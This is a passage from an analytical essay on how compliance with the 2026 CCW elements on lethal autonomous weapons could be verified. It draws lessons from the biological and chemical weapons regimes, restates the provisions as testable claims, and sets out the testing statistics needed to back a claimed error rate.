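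Cuba found this unconvincing and asked for a formal meeting, which took place in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997, ten months after the flight, under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. Both governments presented their evidence, and Soutar invited other parties to send their own assessments. Most of those who took a position saw no causal link between the flight and the infestation, and the insect was already established elsewhere in the Caribbean. In December Soutar reported that it had not been possible to reach a definitive conclusion, because of the technical complexity of the subject and the time that had passed. The convention gave nobody a right of access, which would have allowed an inspector to swab the aircraft's tanks soon after the flight and examine the fields when the insects appeared.

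Russia called the second formal meeting in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories, some of which had received money from the US Department of Defense. The parties opened the meeting on 26 August and held the main discussions from 5 to 9 September. Russia put its questions and documents to both governments. American and Ukrainian experts replied that the laboratories did ordinary public health work, such as tracking animal and human diseases, and that the American money had helped make them safer. Russia said its questions remained unanswered. The final report recorded no consensus on the outcome.

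Russia then became the first state to use Article VI. On 2 November it asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate one.

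Consultation left all three accusations officially unresolved, although the American suspicion in 1980 was correct, Cuba's allegation was probably mistaken, and Russia never produced evidence that persuaded most other governments. This weakness protects guilty states and also harms innocent ones, because a government that tells the truth has no way to prove it to those who doubt it. A state that keeps people in control of its autonomous weapons would be in the same position if a rival accused it of not doing so.

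In 1997 and 2022, consultation forced the accuser to make a specific allegation and put the accused state's explanation on record, where other governments could examine it. That may be enough if the suspicion rests on a misunderstanding that the accused state wants to clear up. Consultation works much less well when the two governments are enemies, which is when most accusations about weapons are likely to arise.

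The parties to the biological convention tried to add inspectors, negotiating a verification protocol from 1995 until July 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. Both objections will come up again over autonomous weapons. Diplomats at the CCW were already making similar ones in 2014. Gubrud's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014) described it as a common remark that nations would never allow anyone to inspect their weapons' software. The biological talks have made little progress since. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would send its proposals to the next review conference, or to an earlier special conference, for a decision on any further action.

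### Chemical weapons: what inspectors found and could not stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has about 500 staff, while the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has a handful.

The system starts with declarations. Within thirty days of joining, a state must list its chemical weapons, where it keeps them, and the plants that have made them since 1946. It must also declare civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities, and update that information every year. Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. At storage sites they counted and sealed munitions, and at destruction plants they stayed while the work went on. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, and by July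 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of it. Routine inspections of civilian industry continue, and before the Covid-19 pandemic there were about 240 a year.

A declaration can be false or incomplete, so the convention also provides for challenge inspections. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any site on another party's territory, declared or not. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so within twelve hours. The inspected state may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and give them some access inside within 108 hours.

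The team and the inspected state negotiate the extent of access on the spot, under a procedure called managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. This works for a search for nerve agent, because inspectors can still take a sample from a drain. It would work poorly for autonomous weapons, because whatever is in dispute may well be on the computers.

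No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the convention's most powerful tool, like the CCW's pool of experts, has never been used. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass them, reveal their intelligence sources, or lead the accused state to demand one in return. Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, because a government hiding a weapons plant cannot be sure that no state will request one, but there is no way to measure how much they do.

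Syria provides the best evidence of what inspectors can and cannot do. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation had shipped all of them out of the country by June 2014. No consultation procedure has produced a comparable result, although Syria's disarmament was due in large part to the threat of force.

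Inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete. An OPCW team formed to assess it raised 26 issues over the next decade and had resolved only seven by late 2024. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration as the questions continued. Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because each answer has to fit the earlier answers, the paperwork and the samples. After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it might need to visit more than a hundred sites beyond those Syria had declared.

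Chemical attacks also continued after Syria joined. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014, which found confirmed or likely use of chemical weapons in 20 cases but had no mandate to say who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW body to identify those responsible, and it attributed four attacks to Syrian government forces and two to the Islamic State group. Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in 2017, so the OPCW's members voted, 82 to 24, to let the organisation assign responsibility itself. Its new team attributed five more attacks to the Syrian air force, including the one that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

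None of this stopped the attacks while Assad's government found them useful. Inspectors had established many of the facts, but Russia's protection kept the consequences mild. Russia's own case shows a different limit. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the substance, and Britain held the Russian state responsible, which Russia denies. Inspectors had verified only the destruction of the stockpile Russia declared, and a few grams of nerve agent are enough for an assassination.

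Still, other governments know far more about chemical weapons in Syria than they have ever learned through Article V about biological weapons anywhere. They could base sanctions, votes and prosecutions on findings that did not come from one of Syria's enemies. The comparison suggests modest expectations for a check on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can establish facts and make lying harder, but whether that changes a government's behaviour depends on what other states do with the facts, and a veto can prevent them from doing much.

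### Whether a ban needs inspectors

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann, who has worked on the technical problems of disarmament since 1985, comes close to saying that an unverified ban on autonomous weapons would be worthless. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he argues that a state that secretly kept forbidden weapons could launch a fatal attack on an honest partner. Fear of such an attack would push honest states to keep weapons of their own. Arms control therefore needs a way for each side to satisfy itself that the others are complying.

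Verification also matters for domestic political reasons. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and doubts about verification were a major issue when it rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999. The US government then commissioned expert studies of the technical problems, which appeared in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. Altmann takes this as evidence of how much verification matters in such debates, but also notes that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext when they did not want to oppose arms control openly. Pretext explains the test-ban case at least as well as real concern about verification does.

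The opposing case rests on bans that have held without inspectors. Altmann himself made it earlier with the American physicist Mark Gubrud. Their *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) lists the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, and on blinding lasers. None has compliance measures of its own, but states regularly respect them all. Nunn relies most on the laser ban, which the CCW parties adopted in 1995, before armies used such weapons widely. Nunn argues that it worked because states acted early and drew a line that engineers could understand, while still allowing lasers for range-finding and targeting. Nunn thinks rules on autonomous weapons should have the same form, banning machines that select and engage people without meaningful human control and regulating the rest.

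The usual reply is that armies gave up very little in these cases. A soldier hit by an ordinary rifle bullet is generally out of the fight, so an expanding bullet adds suffering without much military benefit. Armies also have many ways to disable enemy soldiers without burning their retinas. The history of two bans agreed at the 1899 Hague conference supports this reply. One covered expanding bullets and the other covered projectiles designed to spread poison gas, and neither had inspectors. The bullet ban has largely held in wars between states, but the gas ban failed in the First World War, when armies stuck in the trenches thought that gas might break the deadlock. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders in the ground, and German officials could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile.

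That excuse also bears on Nunn's point about clear lines. The 1899 declaration was quite clear about projectiles, but they were the wrong feature to focus on, so its clarity didn't help once an army had a strong reason to evade it.

The bans that held probably did so partly because violations are hard to hide, and not only because the weapons had low military value. A surgeon can often recognize an expanding bullet or its wound, and doctors, journalists and the Red Cross would notice a group of soldiers with burned retinas. In a sense, doctors in field hospitals have always been inspectors for these bans. Landmines are also hard to hide because they turn up in fields and in casualty records, so researchers can monitor their use. Gubrud and Altmann describe the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a research project run by campaign groups, as the de facto verification mechanism for the treaties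 it covers.

Autonomous weapons look more like gas in 1915 than like dumdum bullets, because their military value could be high and their effects reveal little about whether a human was in control. Altmann notes that an onboard computer can react in fractions of a second, while a remote operator needs seconds for the radio link and perhaps minutes to think. Against an enemy of roughly equal strength, an army can lose its target or the weapon itself during that delay. The effects reveal little because the same aircraft can strike the same truck with or without an operator's order. Gubrud and Altmann warn that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in its software. They see a significant risk that states would secretly prepare that option for weapons they had declared to be under human control.

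That comparison has limits, for two reasons. Gubrud and Altmann expect that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing in fully autonomous operation, which would be hard to conceal on a large scale. Even an unverified ban would make such a programme riskier, since any engineer or foreign satellite could expose it. That argument is weaker now, however, because states can openly do much of the development on weapons that still have an operator and test only the last step in secret.

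The landmine ban is also evidence that states will give up useful weapons without a standing inspectorate. Mines have real military value, but parties to the Mine Ban Convention have destroyed more than 55 million of them. Nunn notes that in 2025 several European states announced or pursued plans to withdraw from the convention because they again saw mines as useful for their defense. Inspectors could not have prevented this, because the states were using the treaty's withdrawal clause rather than cheating. They were responding to a threat from Russia, which had never joined.

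A ban without verification can still be useful. It can stigmatize a weapon, stop some programmes, and give lawyers and officers inside a government something to cite. But it cannot give that government much confidence that an adversary is complying if the adversary has a good reason to cheat and a way to do it unseen. How much this matters depends on which autonomous weapons a rule covers. Gubrud and Altmann judged that transparency, inspections, technical safeguards and investigation of suspicious incidents together would be enough for a ban on fully autonomous weapons aimed at people and at ordinary military targets. They thought states might need stronger measures for weapons of strategic concern, because a hidden advantage in those weapons could decide a war.

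## Turning the agreed text into claims that can be checked

Outsiders can check a claim only if some evidence could show it to be false. One late attack would disprove the claim "This munition cannot attack after its 40 minutes are up." Outsiders cannot check the claim "Our forces keep humans in control", because almost any arrangement could count as control. The set of elements that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 in its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) supports claims of both kinds, but delegates removed several of the more checkable provisions in the last days of drafting.

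### What delegates cut before they agreed

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a complete earlier draft dated 18 December, included a prohibition that covered weapons in storage. States were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use in compliance with IHL. They could keep only the minimum quantity needed for training and developing countermeasures.

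The chair deleted this paragraph on 3 September. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, and the chair thought that "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. It matters a good deal for verification because the other prohibitions concern how states use the weapons, so inspectors who visited a depot in peacetime would have no prohibition to check its contents against. Under the deleted paragraph, a state could have declared its minimum quantity and let inspectors count it, much as the OPCW counted chemical munitions.

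The text lost more language before it was adopted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version doesn't mention design and development or ethical considerations, and it covers only IHL, where earlier drafts covered international law in general. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, terms that engineers could have worked with.

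The terms "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable" were not in the December text, but by July they were in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep. A weapon is predictable if people can tell in advance how it will behave in given conditions, and reliable if it then behaves that way consistently. Testers can express both as rates, so a state might claim that its munition picks the wrong type of vehicle in fewer than 2 of every 100 trials. An explainable system lets people understand why it produced a particular output. "Traceable" is easier to misread. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain told the session that the word generally means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, data and decision logic, and does not usually mean tracing a weapon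 back to an accountable officer.

Even if the text had kept the words about predictability and reliability, nobody could have failed the requirement until someone set a standard. Australia, France and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking how predictable and reliable a weapon had to be.

The adopted text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The December draft asked states to ensure, through testing and training, that people did understand the weapons' capabilities and limitations. The chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, which is true, but the change also lowers what a state has to show. An inspector could have checked compliance with the December version by questioning operators. Under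 the new wording, a state could offer a clear manual as evidence even if no operator had read it.

The paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so citations of these provisions should use the numbers in the final report. The measures for human control were in paragraph 36 in July, 38 in the chair's suggestions for the last session, 37 on 3 September and 36 again on the final day. National legal reviews ended up in paragraph 37.

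### A weapon defined by what it can do

Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and without intervention by a person operating it. The chair recorded that the definition depends only on capability. The United Nations transcript shows that the group considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

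A definition based on what a weapon can do helps an inspector, who can watch a trial but can't observe what a designer intended. If the crew cuts the radio link and the munition still finds and attacks a target, it has the capability to do so without an operator. A state also can't take such a munition out of the category by promising to use it only in a supervised mode.

It is much harder to show that a weapon cannot attack without an operator than to show that it can. A single such attack proves the capability, but a hundred trials without one don't rule it out, because a hidden setting or the next software update might enable it. A state that says its weapon falls outside paragraph 25 would therefore have to disclose more of the software than one that admits its weapon falls inside. Admitting this has fairly minor consequences, since the paragraph describes a category of weapons but does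 not ban it.

The loose phrase "operating together" makes the category wider still. Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated", which limited the system to components the weapon needed to work. Sari, in EJIL: Talk!, gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without it, so the station fell outside the old wording. The chair said the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts this and suggests that states might have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not itself a weapon. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had read an earlier version of the characterization as excluding decision-support systems, but that exclusion is less clear if Sari is right.

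### From provisions to claims

The December text listed five measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
- A bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person, including through real-time machine learning.
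- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.
- A defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects.

Delegates reworked this list until the end. The chair's suggestions for the final session left out the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. Negotiators should include it in the instrument because engagements are easy to count.

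Delegates also disagreed about whether a state has to take every measure. According to the United Nations transcript of that debate, the ICRC called the measures a minimum and said all of them were required, even if the details vary from case to case. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" might turn safeguards into options. A state that limits the duration of an attack but not the area has omitted a required measure on the ICRC's view, but on Canada's it may have made a reasonable choice for the circumstances.

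In the same week, "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". Israel had objected that the old phrase invited people to expect continuous human control over the weapon, when people can also exercise judgement through system design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain added that control by humans is only one of the controls that IHL may require. Greece accepted the new word order because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Still, the new phrase makes it easier for a state to present a software limit as control by itself.

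The table restates the main provisions as claims. It follows the December wording for the individual measures and also includes the four requirements that delegates dropped.

| Provision | Kind of claim | What the state would have to show | Evidence | Who holds it | What would show the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization (paragraph 25) | Design | A weapon it calls non-autonomous cannot find, choose and attack a target without an operator | Software; trials with the operator's link cut | Manufacturer, armed forces | One attack without an operator's input |
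| Ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons | Design | Users can direct the weapon at a specific military objective | Trial results for different targets and surroundings | Test centre, defence ministry | Trials in which it attacks civilian vehicles as readily as military ones |
| Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects (paragraph 32) | Mission limits | The crew could forecast and limit the effects in the conditions of that attack | Mission plan; tests in similar conditions | Unit, test centre | No tests in such conditions, or repeated effects far outside the forecast |
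| Ban on making civilians the object of attack | Judgement | Those who ordered the attack were aiming at a military objective | Orders, intelligence, target profile | Commander, unit | An order to attack people known to be civilians |
| Legal assessment within a chain of command (paragraph 36) | Judgement | A responsible person weighed the legal consequences of this use | Orders, briefings, interviews | Unit, the person concerned | A launch before the assessment, or an assessment that ignored known facts |
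| Limits on targets, time, area and number (paragraph 36) | Mission limits | The crew set the limits and the weapon kept to them | Settings, engagement record, strike locations | Unit; outsiders may know the locations | An attack outside the area or after the deadline |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system (paragraph 36) | Design | Only a person can make such a change | Software; settings before and after flight | Manufacturer, unit | Different settings without a command from a person |
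| Deactivation | Design | The operator can stop the weapon in time, or it disables itself | Trials; stored abort commands | Manufacturer, unit | A timely abort command that did not work, with no self-deactivation |
| Use and effects that people can understand | Design | Operators with normal training can tell how the weapon will behave | Manuals, displays, test reports | Armed forces, manufacturer | Trained operators who misjudge its behaviour in a new trial |
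| Predictability and reliability (not in the final text) | Design | The weapon behaves as forecast at a stated rate | Repeated trials | Test centre | A clearly higher error rate in new trials |
| Traceability and explainability (not in the final text) | Design | Engineers can reconstruct why the software chose a target | Data history, software versions, stored outputs | Manufacturer | An attack that they cannot reconstruct |

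The main difficulty for any outside check is that the state or its contractor holds nearly all of the evidence, as the fifth column shows. Outsiders can usually get access only to the strike site, the wreckage and witness accounts. Turkey's refusal to accept any duty to share source code affects most of the design claims. Inspectors could still test several of these claims by watching trials, provided the trial weapon runs the same software as the weapons in service.

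### Why a person's judgement is hardest to check

Inspectors can usually still test a weapon's design when a dispute arises, and if they distrust one trial, they can ask for another with different targets or in worse weather. A past mission can't be repeated, but its limits are mostly numbers, so inspectors can compare the recorded values with the permitted ones. Judgement leaves much weaker evidence. A record may show when an officer approved a launch and what was on the screen, but it can't show whether the officer took in that information or thought about the people nearby.

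The result of an attack doesn't show whether the officer who approved it took reasonable care either. Singapore reminded the session that the legal standard concerns what could be expected at the time of the decision and does not require perfect prediction. Civilians may die even when the officer took every reasonable care, and an attack approved without looking may still hit a military target such as a tank. An attack outside the permitted area, however, shows at once that something went wrong with the limits.

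It may also be unclear whose judgement an inspector should examine. If people exercise judgement during design and planning as well as at launch, as Israel described, the inspector may have to question the engineer who decided how certain the software must be before it attacks, the planner who drew the search area and the officer who ordered the launch. Each could reasonably say one of the others had dealt with the risk. A state that wanted to avoid a finding against it could spread the decisions so widely that nobody had judged the attack as a whole.

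Finally, there is no agreed standard for judging compliance. The ICRC, which wants the measures to be mandatory, acknowledged that they contain no thresholds, such as a maximum area or flight time. An inspector can establish that an officer allowed the weapon to search for 40 minutes, but would need some other standard to conclude that this was too long.

### An invented mission with four limits

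Imagine that an army launches eight loitering munitions at 14:00 against an enemy brigade. The munitions share data, so they form one system under paragraph 25. The crew limits them to attacking armoured vehicles inside a square 2 kilometres on each side. The munitions may search for up to 40 minutes and make at most six attacks in total.

The crew has chosen a class of target and left the munitions to pick the vehicles, so the system is autonomous under the chair's reading. If planners had picked out a particular column, the state might argue that the system was not autonomous in this attack. A target file dated before 14:00 would support that argument, although the munitions would have the same capabilities in either case.

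The time limit is the easiest to confirm. If the log records the last attack at 14:36, and investigators have reason to trust the clock and the file, the munitions met the 14:40 deadline.

The number of attacks is almost as simple to check, and investigators can compare the log with physical evidence. The army launched eight munitions and six attacked, so it should be able to account for the other two. But the limit of six attacks works only while the munitions can communicate. If jamming isolates one, it may not receive the signal that the others have made six attacks, and could make a seventh. Inspectors would want to see a trial in which the link fails.

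The area is a little harder to check, because the log records the position the munition calculated, which may differ from its true position. With a navigation error of up to 50 metres, an attack recorded inside the area but within 50 metres of its boundary might have happened outside it. That strip makes up 0.39 of the 4 square kilometres, nearly a tenth of the area. To check an attack recorded in that strip, investigators would need the crater or a satellite image.

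For the type of target, the log can show that the software classified all six targets as armoured vehicles, but not that the classification was right. A stored image might show that. Suppose the image of the fourth target shows an armoured ambulance. The ambulance is an armoured vehicle, so the attack could meet all four limits even though IHL protects the ambulance and it should not have been attacked.

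The log does little to show whether the limits were good ones. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the square in three minutes, so what the crew saw at 14:00 is a poor guide to who would be there at 14:36. That might be acceptable on an empty plain far behind the front, but reckless beside a town whose residents were fleeing along the main road. The log could show the same settings and the same six entries in both places. To tell the cases apart, investigators would need to know what the crew had learned about the area, how long they expected that information to stay accurate, and why they thought 40 minutes was short enough.

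### Additions that would move the line

The ICRC wants any binding instrument to include two more rules that would replace some of this judgement with properties an inspector could test. Its proposed paragraph 35 bis would ban systems triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. Inspectors could read the profile, or put dummies in front of the weapon and see whether it attacks. The invented munitions would pass because their profile represents a vehicle, even though they would kill the vehicles' crews.

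The second proposal, 36(b) bis, would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. Somebody has to judge how the bus is being used at that moment. Under the proposed rule, an inspector would mainly have to check that the target list contained no objects like buses. The rule would not have protected the armoured ambulance, because software can mistake an ambulance for a fighting vehicle even if the target list is lawful.

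Human Rights Watch made similar demands in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September. It wanted the prohibitions to cover systems that target people, and the text to refer to international human rights law, but thought both changes could wait for negotiations. Human rights law would extend the text to policing and other uses of force outside armed conflict. It would not make those uses easier to check, because it permits force only when absolutely necessary, which is again a matter of judgement.

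### Compliance stays with the state

Each state reviews its own weapons under paragraph 37. The December text added wording that encourages states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Britain told the September session that this exchange was the most valuable part of the provision because it could build confidence in the standards states apply to their reviews. The exchange might build that confidence, but a state could describe its review procedure in detail without revealing the result for any weapon.

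After an incident, the state investigates itself. The December text required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on possible violations. Peru was also willing to accept "effective mechanisms" without the word "internal", and Ukraine argued that the duty to suppress and investigate violations does not lie exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. On 3 September, the chair instead shortened the paragraph so that it would not interfere in internal matters.

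The December text does not require states to declare weapons, keep engagement records, or show test results or legal reviews to anyone outside their own governments. It also has no procedure for a state that doubts another's account. The chair's United Nations presentation of the adopted elements mentions no such provisions either.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not expand existing ones. It reads "must" in the text as restating only the duties that a given state already has. In its view, the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL, and the rule on mission parameters allows a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person authorized beforehand. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had argued in March for the opposite approach, with negotiators turning the steps before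 deployment into legal requirements.

On Turkey's reading, paragraph 37 does not oblige it to review new weapons, because the explicit treaty duty to do so is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Turkey has not joined. Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some parties to it have none, so membership does not reliably show whether a state reviews its weapons effectively.

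## Checking a weapon before it is used

Before a state uses a new weapon, it can declare that it has the weapon, ask its lawyers whether the weapon is legal, test it, and inspect its hardware and software. Many states already do these legal reviews, tests and inspections, but foreign governments see almost none of this work. No treaty requires a state to declare its autonomous weapons.

### Declaring the weapons

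A useful declaration of autonomous weapons would need to list each type, its operating modes, the targets it can recognize, the software version in service and the number held. No state has to send such a list abroad, but the Pentagon must send parts of one to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes an annual report, required until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must also tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, or waives that policy for a particular weapon. A waiver notice must describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to the copy of the law kept by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI policy.

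The public gets much less information. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

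A state could also honestly leave a weapon off its list because the weapon doesn't meet the state's own definition. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online law journal, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous systems. The US directive and the UN text already differ. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if the Pentagon doesn't intend it to work autonomously in any mode, while the UN characterization depends on what the weapon can do. A drone that could attack alone, but isn't meant to, might therefore fit the UN characterization but not the American category. Capability is the better rule for a declaration, because a rule based on intention would omit the weapons that are easiest to convert.

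Gubrud and Altmann would register every remotely operated weapon with a treaty organization, because such weapons can easily be made autonomous. But *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine has about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. States could register the types and software versions, but at that rate of use a list of individual drones would be out of date within days.

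To verify a declaration, inspectors would need the right to visit units and depots, count the weapons there and compare them with what the state declared. They would also need access to undeclared sites, because a government hiding forbidden weapons would be unlikely to keep them at declared ones.

### National legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The party doesn't have to publish its answer. UNODA's notice of a SIPRI briefing in March 2026 places these reviews in the procurement phase, when the buyer also specifies how people and the machine will interact. Government lawyers may therefore finish a review before outsiders know that the weapon exists.

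The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version of Directive 3000.09, adds a senior review for many autonomous weapons:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
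2. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
3. If a later version differs so much in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures that it falls outside the earlier approval, it needs both approvals again.

The department's General Counsel coordinates on the legal review of these weapons. Several categories need no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against incoming objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

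The third step is useful because it treats a software change as something that can create a new weapon. But the Pentagon itself decides whether a change is large enough to do so. The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Outsiders can read what the reviewers must consider, but not what would lead them to refuse a weapon.

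The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the Department of War (the Pentagon), still showed the January 2023 version. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement is publicly known.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). A Senate committee had meanwhile approved a bill that would write the existing review into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, judged its passage uncertain because the House version left more to the Pentagon.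 A foreign government can't put much trust in a safeguard that the Pentagon can rewrite in three months, though a statute would be harder to change.

Britain has joined the protocol, so its reviews are a treaty duty. Military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre in Shrivenham carry them out. The ministry has published a guide to the procedure but does not normally publish the reviews. Its AI policy of November 2024, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Because British and American wording differs, reviewers in the two countries could disagree about the same weapon. Even if both approved it, an outsider who learned only that would not know what either had required.

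Inspectors can test the facts behind a legal review, though not the legal opinion itself. Suppose British lawyers approved a munition for attacks on warships in open sea, with a search time of no more than 40 minutes. Without seeing the full legal advice, a confidential technical body could ask for the conditions of approval and the software version the lawyers had considered, then compare them with the training manual and the weapons in service. If the manual included instructions for using the munition over a port, the approval would not cover that use.

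### What 3,000 clean trials would show

The American directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for further input. The armed services and the developers run most of the tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses the ones that office oversees. Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate bill would make it responsible for testing autonomous weapons. The same bill would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would also help an inspector who gained access to it.

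Foreign governments may learn a little more about the testing methods. The White House memorandum ordered standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days, to be published "where appropriate". From published methods, other governments could learn what passing a test means, but not how any weapon performed.

The results would have to be extensive to support a strong claim. Suppose a state says that its munition attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 of every 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of running *n* trials without a wrong engagement would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must fall to 5 per cent:

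0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show that the rate of wrong engagements is probably below 1 in 1,000, the state needs about 3,000 trials with no failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700. A hundred trials with no failure show only that the rate is probably below 3 per cent. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 is high for a weapon that an army uses in large numbers, because it would mean about 100 wrong engagements in 100,000 attacks.

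The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which crews will use the weapon. Running the same recorded scene 3,000 times through software that always gives the same answer amounts to one trial. Three thousand varied trials in a desert reveal little about how the weapon will perform in a snowy town, and a new software version may make even the desert results obsolete. Simulation is the obvious way to get enough trials, but Stop Killer Robots told the GGE in March 2026 that simulations can only indicate how simpler systems with fixed rules will behave and cannot reliably test more complex ones. That is probably too pessimistic where engineers can compare a simulator with live trials, but the objection is strong for situations that nobody has tried in the field.

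A weapon might also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognize an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Regulators had access to the cars, but the software could detect the test because it followed a predictable standard procedure. To verify a state's test results, outsiders would have to choose the test weapons and some of the scenes without telling the crew their choices in advance. They would also have to see every result, including failures.

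Military secrecy is a serious obstacle to checking a weapon before it is used. If a trial reveals exactly which markings make a munition hold fire, an enemy can use them to disguise a tank. Testers could withhold the sensor data and give observers only a pass or fail for each scene, but a rival who saw enough of these results would still learn a good deal about how to deceive the weapon.

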